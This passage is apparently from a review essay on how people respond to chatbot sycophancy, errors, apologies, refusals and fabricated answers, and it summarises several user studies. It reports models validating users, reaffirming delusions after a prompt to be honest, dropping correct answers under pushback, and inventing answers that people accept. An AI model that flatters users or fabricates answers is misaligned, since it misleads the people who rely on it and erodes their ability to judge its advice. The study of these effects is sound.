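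### Instructions that work, fail or overcorrect

The obvious instruction to try, "don't be sycophantic", is unreliable. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a model judged between two parties, one of whom was the user. A small Qwen model strongly favoured the user whatever the instruction. Most instructions made GPT-4.1 slightly less biased. "Don't be sycophantic" made it favour the other party by 5.9 points on the study's scale, a harshness that a user could easily mistake for honesty. Under every other instruction, it still favoured the user, by 2.5 to 6.6 points.

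Listing the unwanted behaviours may work better. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a June audit of eight variants of Gemini, compared elaborate reasoning procedures with a short instruction not to agree with false premises, flatter the user or validate unfounded beliefs. The short instruction did better in every variant except Gemini 3.0 Flash, with an average sycophancy score of 1.16 compared with 1.42. Because the short instruction consists entirely of prohibitions, this result casts doubt on the forum advice to avoid "don't", although the audit didn't directly test positive wording.

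A single instruction can also cover several forms of sycophancy. One used as a comparison in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes directions to treat "the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree", to point out missing evidence, and not to change an answer merely because the user pushes back.

Custom instructions in a consumer app may have less effect than instructions in a test, because the company's system prompt is also in the context. A student in the code-repair experiment by Bo and colleagues had told ChatGPT to put honesty ahead of validation, but said chatbots "seem deeply programmed to validate". Others in that study had repeatedly asked "are you sure?" with little success, much like users in the 2024 complaint study.

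The timing of an instruction may matter too. In Luthra's *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (2026), simulated users presented delusional ideas to models including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. When told at the fourth turn to be honest, a model disagreed explicitly, but it went back to affirming the ideas within a few turns once the user returned to them. The models criticised the same claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation.

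Luthra suspects that the model's earlier validating replies, which stay in the context, outweigh a brief correction. The tests were small, mostly used one model and didn't check this explanation. If the explanation is right, users would do better to state the claim neutrally in a new chat than to demand honesty halfway through an old one. The experiments on requests split across several messages led to similar advice.

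Knowing about sycophancy gives only partial protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a simulated user who updates their beliefs with perfect logic after each reply. In one version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and the chatbot could select facts but not invent them. This user fell into delusion less often than one who didn't know. But the risk rose as sycophancy became more likely, and was clearly higher than with an unbiased chatbot once the probability of sycophancy reached 20%. The researchers suggest that a biased selection of true facts is harder to detect than false statements. Real people may be more suspicious than the simulated user, but they also reason less carefully.

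### The costs of a blunter assistant

The experiments described earlier suggest that remedies for sycophancy can make an assistant colder and that people tend to rate a more critical assistant lower. A user who switches on a blunt setting may therefore switch it off before it has done much good.

It is also hard for users to tell whether a remedy has worked, because undeserved agreement is harder to spot than compliments. One forum user changed "You are" to "Be" in their custom instructions and found that ChatGPT sounded like a robot, but that doesn't show whether it would still endorse a poor plan. Skipping the praise when reading a reply has the same limitation, because the advice stays the same. A better check would be to submit the same deliberately flawed plan several times before and after changing the settings, and see whether the criticism improves.

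### Trust after an error

People also adapt to faults other than flattery. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT, and interviewed 12 of them, for *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*. "Banal deception" means that people form false beliefs through ordinary use of a technology, even though the machine doesn't intend to deceive them. Of the respondents, 54% had encountered oversimplified information and 42% outdated information, most often when using ChatGPT for research.

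The interviewees became more cautious after noticing misleading answers. Some lost trust in ChatGPT, while others came to trust it more as they discovered its advantages. People can trust ChatGPT more and also check it more, for example by letting it draft a report and then checking every date. The survey also linked people's reactions to their age, gender, knowledge and tendency to verify information. These findings are self-reported, so they cover only the faults people noticed.

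In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 American undergraduates, dating from December 2022 to January 2024. Students tended to use ChatGPT more in the week after it had apologised to them, and apologies predicted this increase better than any kind of completed task did. The researchers suggest that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT acknowledges a mistake and corrects it.

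However, ChatGPT usually apologises because a user has objected, and users who object are still engaged enough to keep typing. Committed users would therefore receive more apologies even if apologies had no effect on them. Models of that period also often apologised and abandoned correct answers when challenged, so some of these "repairs" may have been sycophancy.

Other signs of trouble, such as revising prompts, expressing frustration and asking for clarification, predicted that students would stop using ChatGPT. ChatGPT's refusals to attempt a task hurt engagement at least as much as its outright errors. These results are also correlations, and they describe models that are now obsolete. But they suggest that visible mistakes don't always drive people away, and that the amount of work users have to do to fix them may matter.

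*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a closer reading of the same logs, describes how students learned through practice to diagnose failures and recover from them. It identifies five kinds of use, including finding and repairing errors and working out how far to trust ChatGPT. Individual students moved between these within a semester, so someone who carefully checks one answer may accept the next without question.

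### Refusals and fabricated answers

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when an assistant without an answer says so and when it makes one up. In February 2026, 599 people in the United States each rated replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies in advance, some correct and some deliberately false. The participants were in five groups, four of which also saw two or four refusals.

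People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with fabricated ones and least with refusals. The published figures imply averages of roughly 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4 on a five-point scale. A short explanation, such as saying that the AI had found conflicting information, made refusals more acceptable only when they were rare.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Satisfaction without explanation | Satisfaction with explanation |
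|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 (difference not significant) |

People rated the fabricated answers about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy and the correct ones about 3.9. They had some doubts but often couldn't tell that an answer was wrong, so they didn't necessarily know they were preferring false answers. They also didn't have to act on the answers or live with the consequences.

Refusing some questions didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people didn't see refusals as a sign of caution. But refusals in this experiment didn't indicate that the other answers were more accurate, because half of those answers were false in every group. The questions also had known answers, so a refusal was a failure to help. People might react differently to an assistant that refuses only when it would otherwise be wrong, though they would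 probably need time to learn that its other answers are more reliable.

A company that trains or selects models by users' immediate satisfaction would have a reason to favour guessing. Fabricated answers can also influence what people believe. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no information to answer. People accepted these false answers more than half the time.

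### Which faults change people's behaviour

These results suggest that users may check more or stop using an assistant when they can see its faults, while agreement and fluent errors leave their reliance unchanged or increase it. The code-repair experiment fits this hypothesis well. Students acted on the sycophantic chatbot's advice about as often as on the less sycophantic one's, although the advice was much worse. Most didn't notice the sycophancy, and several who saw a difference in the replies blamed their own prompts, so they had no reason to distrust the chatbot.

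Other evidence doesn't fit the hypothesis. The students in the chat logs used ChatGPT more after it apologised for visible mistakes. Conspicuous flattery drove some of the forum users away. In the code-repair study, half the students said that chatbots they used in everyday life contradicted themselves to agree with the user, and a few treated an upbeat tone as a warning sign.

People can also mistake good advice for a fault. One student in that study was convinced that a prediction model was not overfitting (too closely tailored to its training data). The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said it was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had disagreed with them.

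A better hypothesis would therefore cover the faults users perceive, real or not, and how easily users can fix them. None of these studies tests this directly. To test it, researchers would need to randomly assign people to assistants with different faults, then record over several weeks what they check and whether they come back.

### Differences by experience

Experience may reduce the harm from sycophancy without making people better at noticing it. Bo and colleagues measured how confident students were in correct and incorrect beliefs about code, on a scale from −100 to 100. In their statistical model, using the sycophantic chatbot lowered this score by about 22 points among students who used AI less, but only about 4 points among heavy users. Heavy users were no more likely to notice the sycophancy. They may have had better habits, such as asking for alternatives, but the study was too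 small to show why they did better, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

Experience also affects how people interpret obvious errors. Ammari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that looked at reactions to nonsensical replies. People who had a background in computer science or used language models heavily treated them as errors and carried on. Novices tended to see them as something the AI had done of its own accord, which they found uncanny and frightening. Such errors could therefore put off beginners more than experienced users.

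In the refusal experiment, people with a stronger need for definite answers gave lower overall ratings to systems that sometimes refused. They were also worse at telling correct answers from fabricated ones. They rated correct answers 0.72 points higher for accuracy than fabricated ones, compared with 0.93 points for people who were more comfortable with uncertainty.
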